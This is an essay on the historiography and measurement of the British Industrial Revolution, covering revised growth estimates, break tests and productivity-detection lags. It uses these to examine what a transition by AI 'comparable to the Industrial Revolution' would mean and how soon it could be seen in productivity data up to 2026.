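The term "industrial revolution" first appeared in French. Riello and O'Brien list uses by Otto in 1799 and Chaptal in 1819, and *Myth, history and the Industrial Revolution*, by the economic historian Donald Coleman (1989), describes a larger number in the 1820s and 1830s. Most of these were figures of speech that compared the new spinning machines and steam engines to France's political revolutions of 1789 and 1830. In 1837 the economist Adolphe Blanqui wrote that the industrial revolution had taken possession of England. Two years later the Belgian writer Natalis Briavoinne devoted a chapter to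 the subject and wrote that the revolution had assumed a definite character in England by 1770.

The German writer Friedrich Engels went to work for his family's firm in Manchester in 1842. He used the term "industrial revolution" in articles in 1844 and in his 1845 book, *Condition of the Working Class in England*. He wrote in the book that it was "well known" that the steam engine and the cotton machines had caused an industrial revolution, but that its historical importance was "only now beginning to be recognised". He thought England had changed at least as much between 1760 and 1844 as France had between the old monarchy and the revolution of 1830. His dates are almost the same as the conventional dates for the Industrial Revolution.

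Engels did not necessarily have better evidence than the British, or understand better where the change would lead. Coleman argues that he came to England already convinced that a great social revolution would happen there, and saw the industrial revolution as its cause. In the book's introduction, Engels predicted an uprising that would make the French Revolution look like child's play, but it never came. In 1892 he admitted that some details of his history were inexact, and explained that no better sources had been available.

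The name took much longer to reach English. Mill wrote in 1848 that opening a country to foreign trade could cause "a complete industrial revolution", and in later editions he weakened this to "a sort of industrial revolution". Riello and O'Brien also include Marx and Engels's *Communist Manifesto* of the same year among the early uses, but Coleman found the term only in a draft of it.

British writers usually credit the name "Industrial Revolution" to the Oxford tutor Arnold Toynbee. Between October 1881 and May 1882, he lectured on the economic history of England from 1760 to 1840. He died in March 1883, and two of his former students reconstructed the lectures from notes. *Lectures on the Industrial Revolution of the Eighteenth Century in England* came out in May 1884, before Engels's book appeared in English in 1887.

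In *The classical economists* (2016), a chapter on Smith, Malthus and Ricardo, Wrigley cites the late spread of the name "Industrial Revolution" as indirect evidence that people at the time had not seen how fundamental the change was. Coleman gives two reasons to doubt this inference. To the British, "revolution" suggested the violence of the French Revolution, which made it an odd word for a set of inventions. "Industry" still usually meant hard work, and people said "manufactures" or "trade" for what we now call industry. People could describe the change without the name, as Edward Baines did in his 1835 history of the cotton trade when he compared the effect of the textile inventions on manufacturing to that of printing on literature.

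Even after the name was settled, historians disagreed about what had happened. *The present and the past in the English industrial revolution 1880-1980* (Cannadine, 1984) shows that each generation of economic historians reinterpreted the event according to the worries of its own time. Until the 1920s, when poverty was a central public concern, they emphasized the harm to workers. From the mid-1920s to the early 1950s, after war and depression, they wrote about booms and slumps. In the prosperous years from the mid-1950s to the early 1970s, they presented the Industrial Revolution as the first case of economic growth. After growth faltered in the 1970s, Cannadine finds, they began to describe the Industrial Revolution as slower and less spectacular.

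Coleman objects that this history should start with Engels rather than Toynbee, and he adds that the popular image of the Industrial Revolution also changed. For about sixty years from the 1890s, people saw it mainly as a social catastrophe, but by the 1980s British politicians were celebrating it as a triumph of free enterprise.

People today who call AI "comparable to the Industrial Revolution" and mean its effect on growth are using an interpretation that became standard among historians only in the 1950s. Toynbee's first readers would have taken the phrase mainly as a warning about what would happen to workers.

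### Missing data and mistaken theory

Workers and journalists noticed the machines within about twenty years, but people took much longer to recognize growth in the whole economy. Ministers were describing a transformed country by the 1820s, six decades after the conventional start of the Industrial Revolution, and even then they were generalizing from cotton. People were slowest to recognize that growth could last. Economists were still ruling this out in 1817, and Mill doubted it a generation later.

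People were slow to recognize faster growth mainly because they lacked data. Liverpool and Huskisson had no figures for total output, and they had to wait for the wars to end before they could tell a lasting improvement from a temporary one. They held no theory that prevented them from seeing the growth, and a modern statistical office would have helped them a great deal.

Wrigley's table would have helped Ricardo much less. Given the table in 1817, he could have replied that coal also comes out of the land, that miners dig the easiest seams first, and that returns would fall in mining as they did in farming. To conclude otherwise, he would have needed to see that the supply of coal was large enough, and steam power useful enough, to hold off the limit for a very long time. Someone with that idea could have made a reasonable case for lasting growth without the table, using common knowledge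 about the coal trade.

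## Whether there was a sharp break to recognize

Economic historians have since estimated Britain's total output, which ministers in the 1820s had no figures for. Some of these estimates go back to the thirteenth century, and most of the recent ones show no sudden jump in growth in the late eighteenth century. People at the time may not have noticed a jump because there hardly was one.

These figures also matter for forecasts of transformative AI, because a transition "comparable to the industrial revolution" means something different whenever historians revise their account of the Industrial Revolution, which they have done heavily since 1962.

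### How historians estimate early growth

Historians can estimate a country's past output by adding up either what each industry produced or what people earned in wages, rents and profits. The two methods should agree, since everything sold becomes somebody's income, but for England they don't. Crafts and Mills (2016), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, note that Gregory Clark's income-based estimates make people no richer at the time of the Industrial Revolution than 400 years earlier. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues, who worked from production, found that output per head grew by an average of about 0.2 percent a year over the five centuries before the Industrial Revolution, which would have raised it about 2.7-fold.

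The production method needs a record for every industry, and many trades left none. Berg and Hudson (1990), in *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution*, describe how the economic historian Nicholas Crafts filled the gaps in his influential 1985 estimates. He had no direct evidence of national farm output, so he inferred it from population, incomes and prices. For services before 1801, he assumed output grew as fast as population.

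Historians then have to decide how much weight to give each industry. Mokyr, in *The New Economic History and the Industrial Revolution*, quotes Crafts's figures for 1760 to 1800, in which cotton output grew by 7.6 percent a year and leather output by 0.6 percent. If the rest of industry grew by 1 percent a year, the same production records would give total growth of about 1.3 percent a year if cotton made up 5 percent of industrial output, and 2 percent if it made up 15 percent.

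Estimates of industrial growth in the late eighteenth century depend heavily on which cotton prices are used. In the 1990s, Javier Cuenca argued that cotton prices had fallen rapidly after 1770, which would mean that output had grown faster than Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley believed. His revision raised the estimate of industrial growth from 1.27 to 2.61 percent a year. Crafts and Harley disputed his prices and replied that his figures could be right only if cotton had been a far larger part of industry in 1770 than historians had assumed.

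For the whole economy, the competing estimates of growth from 1760 to 1801 were 1 percent and 1.4 percent a year. Mokyr calculates that total output would have risen by 49 percent at the lower rate and 75 percent at the higher one. Population rose by about 40 percent in the same years, so output per head rose by either 6 percent or 25 percent, depending largely on the price of cotton.

### The revised growth figures

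Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole were the first to apply national accounting to the period, in *British Economic Growth 1688–1959* (1962). They found that after 1785 output per head rose more than three times as fast as it had earlier in the century. This fitted the conventional dates of the Industrial Revolution well.

*The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* (Wrigley 2003) compares two estimates of how much output per head grew from 1760 to 1831. Deane and Cole put the increase at 87 percent, and Crafts at only 29 percent. Crafts's yearly rates were 0.01 percent in 1760–80, 0.35 percent in 1780–1801 and 0.52 percent in 1801–31. (These rates compound to about 26 percent, slightly less than the total Wrigley gives.) Crafts put growth in 1700–60 at 0.31 percent a year, so on his figures output per head grew hardly any faster at the end of the eighteenth century than at the beginning.

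The table gives both sets of estimates in percent a year, as Mokyr compiled them. The industry columns show total output, not output per head.

| Period | Output per head, Deane and Cole | Output per head, Crafts | Industrial output, Deane and Cole | Industrial output, Crafts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1700–60 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| 1760–1800 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 1.24 | 1.96 |
| 1800–30 | 1.61 | 0.52 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
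| 1830–70 | 1.98 | 1.98 | 2.9 | – |

On Crafts's figures, the big rise in the growth of output per head came after 1830, near the end of the conventional period. But even on these figures, industrial growth tripled after 1760, and he and Harley continued to hold that the structure of the economy had undergone a genuine Industrial Revolution.

The revision also raised estimates of how rich Britain was in 1760. Historians' estimates of the mid-nineteenth-century economy have hardly changed since Deane and Cole, so slower growth implies a higher starting level. If output per head in 1831 is set at 100, growth of 87 percent since 1760 implies a starting level of about 53, while growth of 29 percent implies about 78. The slower growth rate therefore makes the average Briton of 1760 about 45 percent richer than Deane and Cole supposed. Wrigley puts the difference in total output higher, at about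 60 percent, probably because the two sets of estimates also imply different population growth.

On the gradualist view, British growth sped up slowly and from an already high level of income. If Britain was already rich in 1760, much of its growth must have come earlier. Crafts (2023) redid the calculations with improved data in *The sources of British economic growth since the industrial revolution* and still found that productivity growth had been very slow to accelerate.

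### Why a fast-changing industry barely moves the total

Slow growth in total output does not show that technology changed slowly. Mokyr imagines an economy in which a modern sector produces 10 percent of output and grows by 4 percent a year, while the rest grows by 1 percent. Total growth is 1.3 percent a year at first and still only 1.39 percent after ten years. The modern sector makes up a fifth of the economy after thirty years and a third after fifty. The two sectors reach the same size only after 74 years, when total growth is 2.5 percent.

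Mokyr concludes that an abrupt change in the growth of the whole economy was mathematically impossible, and that it would be unsurprising if the effects did not show until 1830 or 1840. His numbers fit Britain, but the delay depends on the modern sector growing at a modest rate. If that sector grew by 40 percent a year, total growth would be 4.9 percent in the first year, and the two sectors would be the same size within seven years. The British case therefore does not guarantee that a new technology will take decades to affect total growth.

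### Growth before the factories

*When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) uses English records of wages and population from 1250 to 1870 to look for the start of this earlier growth. It estimates productivity, which is how much an economy produces from given amounts of labor, land and equipment.

Their method relies on the diminishing returns to land that Ricardo described, which make wages fall when population grows and rise when plague kills workers. Bouscasse and colleagues measured the strength of this effect from the Black Death, comparing the 1340s with the 1360s, and found that a 1 percent fall in population raised wages by about 0.7 percent. They count any change in wages that population cannot explain as a change in productivity. In their simplest model,

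log wage = constant + log productivity − 0.7 × log population.

If population grows by 10 percent and wages stay the same, for example, productivity must have risen by about 7 percent.

England had almost exactly the same combination of wages and population in 1630 as in 1300, which suggests that productivity had not grown in more than three centuries. During the seventeenth century, wages began to exceed what the earlier relationship between wages and population would predict. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity growth was zero before 1600, about 2 percent a decade from 1600 to 1800, and about 5 percent a decade from 1810 to 1860.

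The size of the later acceleration depends heavily on the model. With only land and labor included, productivity after 1810 grew by 19 percent a decade. Adding capital, such as machines and buildings, lowers the figure to 16 percent. It falls to 5 percent once the model allows for the declining importance of land, as coal replaced fodder and firewood. Bouscasse and colleagues accept that whether to call land's declining importance a rise in productivity or a change in the economy's structure depends on how detailed the model is. The economy grew quickly in every version, but the versions differ on how much of that growth counts as a break in productivity.

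Bouscasse and colleagues estimated only the date of the earlier break. They fixed the later one at 1810 in advance, to represent the Industrial Revolution. The most likely decade for the earlier break was the 1600s, but their simplest model gives a 59 percent chance that it came before 1640 and 73 percent that it came before 1680, so the true date could easily be decades later.

Shaw-Taylor's *When did England and Wales industrialise?* uses men's occupations as its measure, which requires no prices or weights. For 1600 to 1800, his team relied mainly on more than two million wills and probate inventories, which are lists of a dead person's belongings. For the nineteenth century, they added censuses and 2.5 million baptism records, which had to state the father's occupation, according to the University of Cambridge's *Nation of makers* (2024).

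Trades that made physical products, from weaving and blacksmithing to building, employed about 17 percent of men in 1381, 30 percent in 1601 and 43 percent in 1701. The share then stayed almost flat until after 1900. On this measure, the shift into manufacturing that historians had placed between 1750 and 1850 was over before 1750.

Shaw-Taylor still finds that manufacturing changed after 1750. Before then, it could make up more of the economy only if a larger share of men worked in it, mostly with hand tools. Factory machinery then raised output per worker so much that manufacturing could expand without a larger share of the workforce. Although the national share of men in industry stayed flat, there were large shifts between regions. In Norfolk, probably the most industrial county in 1700, the share of men in industry fell from 63 to 39 percent during the eighteenth century, as textile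 work moved to the northern coalfields.

The data cover only men, which is a serious gap because Shaw-Taylor estimates that the share of adult women who worked fell from between 60 and 80 percent in 1760 to 43 percent in 1851. Hardy (2016), in *The making of Industrial Britain*, cautions that occupation is only one way of measuring change. But he also notes that eighteenth-century writers, including Adam Smith, traced the rise of English manufactures to the reign of Elizabeth I, which ended in 1603.

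### The case for a real break

Berg and Hudson argued that the revised totals were too unreliable to show that no Industrial Revolution took place, and that even accurate totals could not show this.

Berg and Hudson first questioned the reliability of Crafts's weights, which were based on workforce estimates that Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson had drawn mainly from burial records. Lindert warned that the margin of error for large groups such as industry and agriculture could be as high as 60 percent. Burial records also seldom gave occupations for women and children, who probably made up a larger part of the manufacturing workforce in these years than at any other time. Crafts's sample of industries left out food processing, distilling, metal wares, furniture, chemicals and engineering. Berg and Hudson thought these gaps probably made growth look slower than it was.

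Evidence from trade suggests that many British industries were improving. If only cotton, iron and a few others had improved, we would expect Britain to have imported the goods it made less efficiently. But Mokyr reports that Peter Temin found from export figures that Britain also kept its advantage in linen, glass, pottery, buttons, soap, candles and paper.

Berg and Hudson were right that the early figures were fragile, but better data have so far supported the finding of slow overall growth. The estimates that Broadberry and colleagues published in 2015 show a rise in growth during the Industrial Revolution close to what Crafts and Harley had found, and much smaller than Deane and Cole's.

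Berg and Hudson's other argument is stronger because it would hold even if the totals were exact. Measured productivity may grow slowly when methods are changing fastest. Early steam engines, for example, broke down often and soon became obsolete, and new factory workers had to learn unfamiliar skills and discipline. Berg and Hudson cited evidence that productivity growth in England lagged the rise in patenting by about 40 years. New products are also hard to measure in national accounts because they have no earlier price or quantity for comparison.

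Wool is Berg and Hudson's best example of what a national total can hide. British output rose by 150 percent over the eighteenth century, which the industry could have achieved by gradually extending its old methods. But Yorkshire's share rose from about 20 to about 60 percent. These shares imply that Yorkshire's output grew about 7.5-fold, while output elsewhere rose by only a quarter. Berg and Hudson argue that growth on that scale in one county required new kinds of cloth, credit, trading links and business organization. Someone living in Yorkshire would therefore have had good reason to speak of a revolution that was not apparent from the national figures.

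### Statistical tests for a break

Economists have also tried to settle the matter with formal tests. Some estimate whether output returns to its previous path after a shock, such as a war or a burst of invention, or stays permanently higher or lower. These tests need an assumption about the shape of the underlying path.

Crafts, Stephen Leybourne and Terence Mills argued that the trend in British industrial output from 1700 to 1913 shifted at random rather than following a fixed straight line. Greasley and Oxley (1994) replied in *Structural change and unit root testing* that no single pattern fitted the whole period. They found three phases and identified the middle one, from 1780 to 1851, as the Industrial Revolution. In *Endogenous Growth, Trend Output, and the Industrial Revolution*, Greasley and Oxley (1997) argued that shocks had long-term effects in those years. This would make the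 Industrial Revolution a distinct epoch, with a start and an end that a test could find.

Crafts and Mills rejected this. They thought an industrial revolution was marked by a large rise in trend growth, whether or not shocks had lasting effects. They also thought Greasley and Oxley had compared the data with the wrong path. Output that accelerates along a smooth curve will stay on one side of a straight line for decades, which can look like the lasting effect of a shock. When Crafts and Mills repeated the test in 2016 on newer data, they could not rule out lasting shocks to industrial output between 1782 and 1851 if they measured it against straight lines, but they could if they used a curve. The test therefore can't establish a separate epoch unless researchers first decide what steady growth looks like.

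Crafts and Mills also estimated trend growth directly, using Broadberry's figures for output per head and extending them to 1913.

| Period | Trend growth per year | 95 percent range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 1663 | 0.03% | 0.00–0.06% |
| 1663–1707 | 0.84% | 0.68–1.00% |
| 1707–1822 | 0.27% | 0.21–0.33% |
| After 1822 | 1.03% | 0.97–1.09% |

On these estimates, growth accelerated twice, a century before the conventional start of the Industrial Revolution and about sixty years after it. After the first acceleration, growth fell back by about two-thirds. An observer in 1700 who had correctly detected faster growth and announced a new era would soon have seemed mistaken.

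The narrow ranges understate the uncertainty because they take the dates of the breaks as given. Crafts and Mills chose those dates by eye, starting from Broadberry and colleagues' account. Another team allowed for two breaks in a version of the same series extended to 2011 and placed them in 1582 and 1853.

Crafts and Mills also tried a method that lets the trend change gradually instead of at fixed dates. Output varied so much from year to year that they found no statistically significant difference in trend growth between periods. Taken literally, the results could not even rule out zero trend growth after the Industrial Revolution. Crafts and Mills considered that conclusion inappropriate and preferred the model with fixed breaks. That is reasonable, since output per head clearly grew in the nineteenth century, but they could choose that model partly because they already knew what had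 happened.

### Growth that did not stop

Wrigley accepts the slower growth figures and still calls the Industrial Revolution one of the most momentous changes in history. He thinks its key feature lay "less in an acceleration in growth than in the absence of any deceleration".

Wrigley compares England with the Netherlands, which had grown in much the same way a century or more earlier. About 40 percent of the Dutch workforce was in farming in the 1670s, the same share as in England in 1800. A quarter of the Dutch population lived in towns of at least 5,000 people in 1600, nearly as large a share as in England two centuries later. Dutch growth then slowed toward the end of the seventeenth century, and Wrigley thinks English growth would probably have done the same without coal.

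The absence of a slowdown is more impressive given population growth. By the early nineteenth century, the English population was growing fast enough to double in just over 40 years, and earlier experience suggested that such growth would reduce output per head. Crafts estimates that output per head instead rose by 0.52 percent a year in 1801–31. That is slow by modern standards, but Wrigley regards any increase at all in a long-settled country with so many more people to feed as evidence that something remarkable was happening.

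This account fits the evidence better than a sudden jump does, but it makes the Industrial Revolution harder to recognize. A statistician can see growth speed up, but to see that it has failed to slow down, they need a sound reason to expect a slowdown and must wait until it is overdue. That could take a very long time. In Bouscasse and colleagues' model, even modest productivity growth can keep wages high for centuries before they sink back, as happened after earlier golden ages. In 1750, England's growth since the previous century could have been another temporary golden age.

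### What "comparable to the Industrial Revolution" would then mean

These historians agree that Britain was transformed in the long run, but disagree about which change to call the Industrial Revolution. National income grew gradually, while patents and cotton output grew much faster, and Mokyr thinks no test or fact can settle which is the true measure. Anyone who uses the Industrial Revolution as a benchmark for AI has to choose among these measures, and each choice leads to a very different forecast.

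If the benchmark is a jump in growth, the size of the jump depends on whose estimates one uses and whether one measures it as a ratio or in percentage points. In Crafts and Mills's estimates, trend growth in output per head rose from 0.27 to 1.03 percent a year in the 1820s, which is almost a fourfold increase but only about three-quarters of a percentage point. In a country where output per head now grows by 2 percent a year, a fourfold increase would raise growth to about 8 percent, which no leading economy has ever sustained. An increase of three-quarters of a point would leave growth below 3 percent, and many people would not notice the difference.

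If the benchmark is the start of lasting growth, AI could not repeat it, because growth has already started. Bouscasse and colleagues date that start to the seventeenth century, well before the steam engine. The closest equivalent would be Wrigley's version, in which a new technology removes a limit that would otherwise have ended growth. If growth was going to fade over the coming century and AI kept it at 2 percent, AI would have done what coal did for Britain, but growth would have stayed at the same rate. An observer could credit AI with the transition only by knowing what would have happened without it.

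A benchmark based on work would be easier to check, since governments now count occupations regularly. It would also be surprisingly low, since manufacturing's share of the male workforce rose by only 13 percentage points between 1601 and 1701. Karnofsky's condition that AI be able to do most of the jobs of 2016 describes a far larger change. By the same measure, the century from 1750 to 1850 would not count as a transition, despite its cotton mills, steam engines and railways.

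## How long it takes to detect a change in economic growth

Unlike Britain in the 1820s, the United States has official productivity figures, which now come out about five weeks after each quarter ends. Even so, American economists took years to recognize two large changes in trend growth, a slowdown in the early 1970s and an acceleration in the mid-1990s.

Both were changes in labor productivity, which is output per hour of work. Output per head can also rise because people work longer hours, but hours can't keep rising indefinitely, so economists looking for a lasting change usually watch output per hour.

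### Two changes that economists were slow to see

*Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) collected the forecasts that US economists published while productivity growth was changing. In hindsight, trend productivity growth was about 3 percent a year until the mid-1960s, about 1.5 percent in the 1970s, and nearly 3 percent again in the late 1990s.

The president's Council of Economic Advisers estimated trend growth at 2.8 percent in 1970, then lowered its estimate to 2.4 percent in 1974, 2.1 percent in 1977 and 1.5 percent in 1979. Economists now usually date the slowdown to 1973, so the council took about six years to recognize its full size. The delay probably did harm. According to Kahn and Rich's *Tracking Productivity in Real Time*, many people believe that policymakers overestimated how fast the economy could grow, kept interest rates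 too low, and so contributed to the double-digit inflation that followed.

The table shows estimates of long-run productivity growth, in percent a year, from before and after the acceleration of the mid-1990s. The last row comes from a simple formula explained below.

| Estimate made early in | 1995 | 1997 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2004 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Council of Economic Advisers | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
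| Congressional Budget Office | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Updating rule | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

By early 1999, two of the three forecasts had risen by only 0.1 points since 1995. All three jumped in 2000. Kahn and Rich think it was only during the recession of 2001, when productivity held up better than economists expected, that most of them accepted that the faster growth would last. That was about five years after growth sped up.

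The main difficulty was noise. Edge and colleagues found that productivity growth typically varied from year to year by about as much as the trend had shifted, so a year of 3 percent growth could have reflected a new trend or just been a good year. Quarterly figures are much noisier. Kahn and Rich found that the annual rate was above 5 percent or below zero in 43 percent of quarters since 1947. Productivity also tends to fall in recessions and rise sharply when recovery begins, which can look like a change of trend.

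Even half a century of data did not clearly show whether growth had changed. Edge and colleagues tested the figures for 1948 to 2003 for a single break in growth. If there had been no break, evidence as strong as theirs would still have appeared about one time in ten, and statisticians usually want that chance to be below one in twenty. Including farms lowered that chance from about one in ten to about one in a hundred. A test for a single break may also miss a fall and a rise in growth that partly cancel out.

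### The updating rule

Edge and colleagues found that one formula matched the published forecasts very well:

new estimate = old estimate + gain × (latest growth − old estimate)

The gain is the share of each surprise that the forecaster treats as lasting. With a gain of zero the estimate never changes, and with a gain of one the forecaster simply believes the latest figure. The best value depends on how much the trend moves compared with the noise. If φ is the variance of yearly changes in the trend divided by the variance of the noise, the best gain is

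gain = (φ / 2) × (√(1 + 4/φ) − 1).

Edge and colleagues used a yearly gain of 0.115, which corresponds to a φ of about 0.015. At that value, the trend typically moves about an eighth as much in a year as the noise does.

Suppose that trend growth rises from 2 to 3 percent and that growth is exactly 3 percent in every later year. The forecaster's estimate starts at 2 percent, and each year it closes 11.5 percent of the remaining gap. It rises by 0.115 points in the first year, to 2.115 percent, and by 0.102 points in the second, to 2.217 percent. The estimate reflects half of the change after about 6 years and nine-tenths of it after about 19.

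Edge and colleagues took the rule's gain from an earlier study of economic growth that used data up to 1995, before the acceleration, so they did not choose it with hindsight. The rule still reproduced the dips in the forecasts in 1997 and 2002.

The right gain is very uncertain. Edge and colleagues also tried a gain of about 0.08, which would mean recognizing half of a change after about eight years, and one of about 0.22, which would mean about three years. One of the studies they cite could not rule out a gain of zero. The six-year figure is therefore a rough description of how American forecasters behaved, and better forecasters might have recognized changes sooner.

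### How the size of a change affects the wait

Because the gain is fixed, the rule's estimate of trend growth takes just as long to reflect half of a huge change as half of a tiny one. That is unrealistic for very large changes, because nobody would keep using a rule that was so far off. If growth jumped from 3 to 30 percent, the estimate would be only 6.1 percent after a year.

For comparing changes of different sizes, it is better to ask when average growth since the change would stand clear of the noise. Assume that growth typically varies by 1.5 percentage points from year to year, about what Edge and colleagues found, and that the observer knows the old average exactly. The standard error, a measure of how far noise is likely to push an average off, is then 1.5 divided by the square root of the number of years. A common threshold for a real change is two standard errors, which gives

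years needed = (3 / size of the change in percentage points)².

| Change in growth | Size in points | Years needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Britain after 1801, on Crafts's figures | 0.35 | about 73 |
| From 2 to 3 percent | 1 | 9 |
| The US changes of the 1970s and 1990s | about 1.5 | 4 |
| From 3 to 6 percent | 3 | 1 |
| From 3 to 30 percent | 27 | less than 1 |

Detecting a change in growth takes four times as long if the change is half as large. A statistician with perfect British records who started counting in 1801 could not have detected the change in growth until about 1874, seven years before Toynbee began his lectures on the Industrial Revolution. If annual growth jumped to 30 percent, it would be 18 standard errors above the previous average after one year.

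Most of the assumptions make a change look easier to detect than it would be. The formula assumes accurate data, noise that is independent from year to year, a sudden and permanent change, and an observer who knows when it began. Britain's growth probably also varied by more than 1.5 points a year, since so much depended on the harvest. At the dates in the table, the measured average has only an even chance of having crossed the threshold. The observer would have to wait about twice as long for a four-in-five chance.

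A very large acceleration would be easy to detect even if it were gradual. If growth started at 3 percent and rose by one point every year, average growth would cross the threshold in the third year, when growth reached 6 percent. Economists would certainly notice one extraordinary year, but it would not prove that the growth would last, because economies can rebound strongly from a war or a slump.

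Recognizing a transition takes decades when growth is as gradual as Britain's was, as the objection to the impact-based definition assumes. It would not take decades to recognize the tenfold acceleration that many forecasters have in mind, at least once the growth had begun.

### Models that look for a switch

Economists can also use a regime-switching model, which assumes that the economy moves between a few distinct states, such as fast and slow growth, and estimates the probability of each. Unlike the fixed-gain rule, it can change its estimate quickly once the evidence favors a different state, and change it little after a bad year that looks temporary.

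Yearly noise makes a change in trend growth slow to detect. Kahn and Rich, then at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, estimated trend growth at 2.9 percent in the fast state and 1.3 percent in the slow one. If yearly noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, a year of 2.9 percent growth multiplies the odds of the fast state by about 1.8. Ignoring the chance of further switches, an observer who began with a 5 percent probability of fast growth would need about five such years to reach even odds.

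Kahn and Rich detected changes in growth sooner by adding inflation-adjusted data on hourly pay and consumer spending. In standard growth theory, both follow the same long-run trend as productivity, because people can't indefinitely earn and spend more than the economy produces. Short-term disturbances affect the three series differently, so comparing them makes their shared trend easier to see.

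To test the model, they gave it only the data available in August of each year. The probability of fast growth had clearly risen by 1998, and by 1999 it was almost the same as with full hindsight. They concluded that the model could have given a first sign within a year of the change and a conclusive one within two.

But Kahn and Rich built the model in 2006, when they already knew about both changes, and it did worse on the next change. In 2005, weak pay growth raised its estimated probability of slow growth. Statisticians then revised the pay figures upward, the probability fell below 5 percent, and Kahn and Rich called the episode a "false alarm". Later figures suggest growth had in fact slowed. Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, puts growth in output per hour at 3.3 percent a year from 1996 to 2004 and 1.5 percent from 2005 to 2022.

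A model with two states would also describe explosive growth poorly. If productivity grew by 30 percent, Kahn and Rich's model would soon assign a probability close to 1 to the fast state, but trend growth in that state is only 2.9 percent.

### Revisions and hindsight

Economists in the late 1990s also had misleading data. In early 1997, official figures showed that productivity had grown by 0.7 percent in 1996, so growth appeared to be slowing. By early 2000, statisticians had raised the 1996 figure to 2.7 percent, partly because they had changed how they measured output.

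Better data would not have removed the lag. When Edge and colleagues applied their updating rule to the revised figures, it gave a trend of 1.9 percent in 2000, the same as with the original data, but the estimate rose gradually from 1.7 percent in 1995 instead of jumping from a lower level. The revisions explain why forecasts rose suddenly in 2000, but even with the revised figures, noise would have made them rise slowly.

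Some revisions come much later. *Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth* (Goto, Jacobs and van Norden, 2025) tracks the Congressional Budget Office's estimates of trend growth in total factor productivity, which measures how much the economy produces from its labor and capital together. The office first estimated trend growth for 1999 at 1.3 percent, but in 2021 it published estimates of at least 2.6 percent for the same year.

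The office's estimate of trend growth for 2010 changed even more, from 1.2 percent at first to 0.6 percent and then to about 3 percent in 2021. The official figure for actual growth in 2010 stayed near 3 percent throughout, but the office revised its judgment of how much of that growth was trend and how much was temporary recovery.

Goto and colleagues found that growth data from later years reduced uncertainty about trend growth more than data revisions did. They started with the uncertainty, measured as variance, about trend growth in output per hour in the coming year. About two-thirds of that variance remained once statisticians had published and fully revised the year's figures, and about a quarter remained after 12 more years of data. Because the margin of error is proportional to the square root of the variance, it would still be about half its original size after those 12 years.

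### Why productivity can fall at first

Berg and Hudson's point that measured productivity can lag behind new methods applies beyond the Industrial Revolution, and a new technology may even lower measured productivity at first. This is most likely for what economists call a general purpose technology, one that spreads widely, keeps improving and leads to many further inventions. Carollo, Crane and other economists at the US Federal Reserve Board judge in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that AI appears to have all three features.

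Firms have to learn how to use such a technology, and national statistics don't count much of that work. Suppose a firm's 100 workers produce 100 units a year. If it takes five of them off production to redesign everyone's jobs around AI, output falls to 95 units and measured productivity falls by 5 percent, even though the five workers have made something of value. If the redesign later lets the 100 workers produce 110 units, measured productivity rises by about 16 percent from its low point, while the true improvement is only 10 percent. Economists call this dip and recovery the productivity J-curve.

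Thomas Edison opened his New York power station in 1882, but electricity did not raise productivity much in American factories until the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David explained that factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the old system of shafts and belts. They gained much more once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to suit the work. Computers were also slow to raise productivity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and productivity did not surge until almost a decade later.

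Jason Furman, a former chair of the Council of Economic Advisers, thinks some firms are now in the dip. In an interview for the Chinese business outlet Yicai (Feng, *Has AI Really Raised Productivity?*, 2026), he said that some firms have hired many people to work out how to use AI but have no extra output yet. He said most firms have not really adopted it, while perhaps a tenth have learned to use it well and are much more productive.

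BMO Economics describes a March 2026 survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta in which nearly 750 executives perceived larger productivity gains from AI than their firms' measured results showed. The likely explanation, according to the survey, is that revenue takes time to follow. Executives could also be too optimistic about a technology they have just paid for.

Messer (2026) argues in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* that the gains from AI won't appear in the data until companies stop using it to cut costs and start building with it. This can't be the whole explanation, because a firm that produces the same output with fewer hours of work also raises its output per hour.

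Because of the J-curve, weak productivity figures could mean either that AI does little for productivity or that large gains are on the way. Past productivity dips have had no standard length, so someone who expects the gains can always say that it is too early to see them. To test that claim, economists need to look at whether productivity is growing faster at firms that adopted AI early than at other firms.

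### The American figures for 2026

US labor productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). That is how much productivity would grow in a year if it kept up that quarter's pace. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports that productivity rose 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter.

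The bureau is still revising its growth figures. It first put second-quarter growth at 1.4 percent, as Newsroom America reported in August. By November it had raised the figure to 2.1 percent, according to the Chinese financial site JRJ's *US Nonfarm Output per Hour Rises 3.6 Percent in Third Quarter* (2026).

Li, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, calculates that output per hour grew by 2.5 percent a year between early 2023 and mid-2026. That is one percentage point faster than from 2005 to 2022, but slower than in the boom of 1996 to 2004.

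By the test used above, a one-point rise takes nine years to detect, so economists would have to wait until about 2032. After just over three years, average growth is only slightly more than one standard error above the old average. A forecaster who started at 1.5 percent and followed the updating rule would now estimate trend growth at about 1.8 percent.

The result also depends on the starting date. *Q1 2026* (Fleming, 2026) reports growth of 2.1 percent a year since the end of 2019 but only 1.4 percent since early 2021. Starting from 2023 because growth picked up then will make a lucky spell look like a trend.

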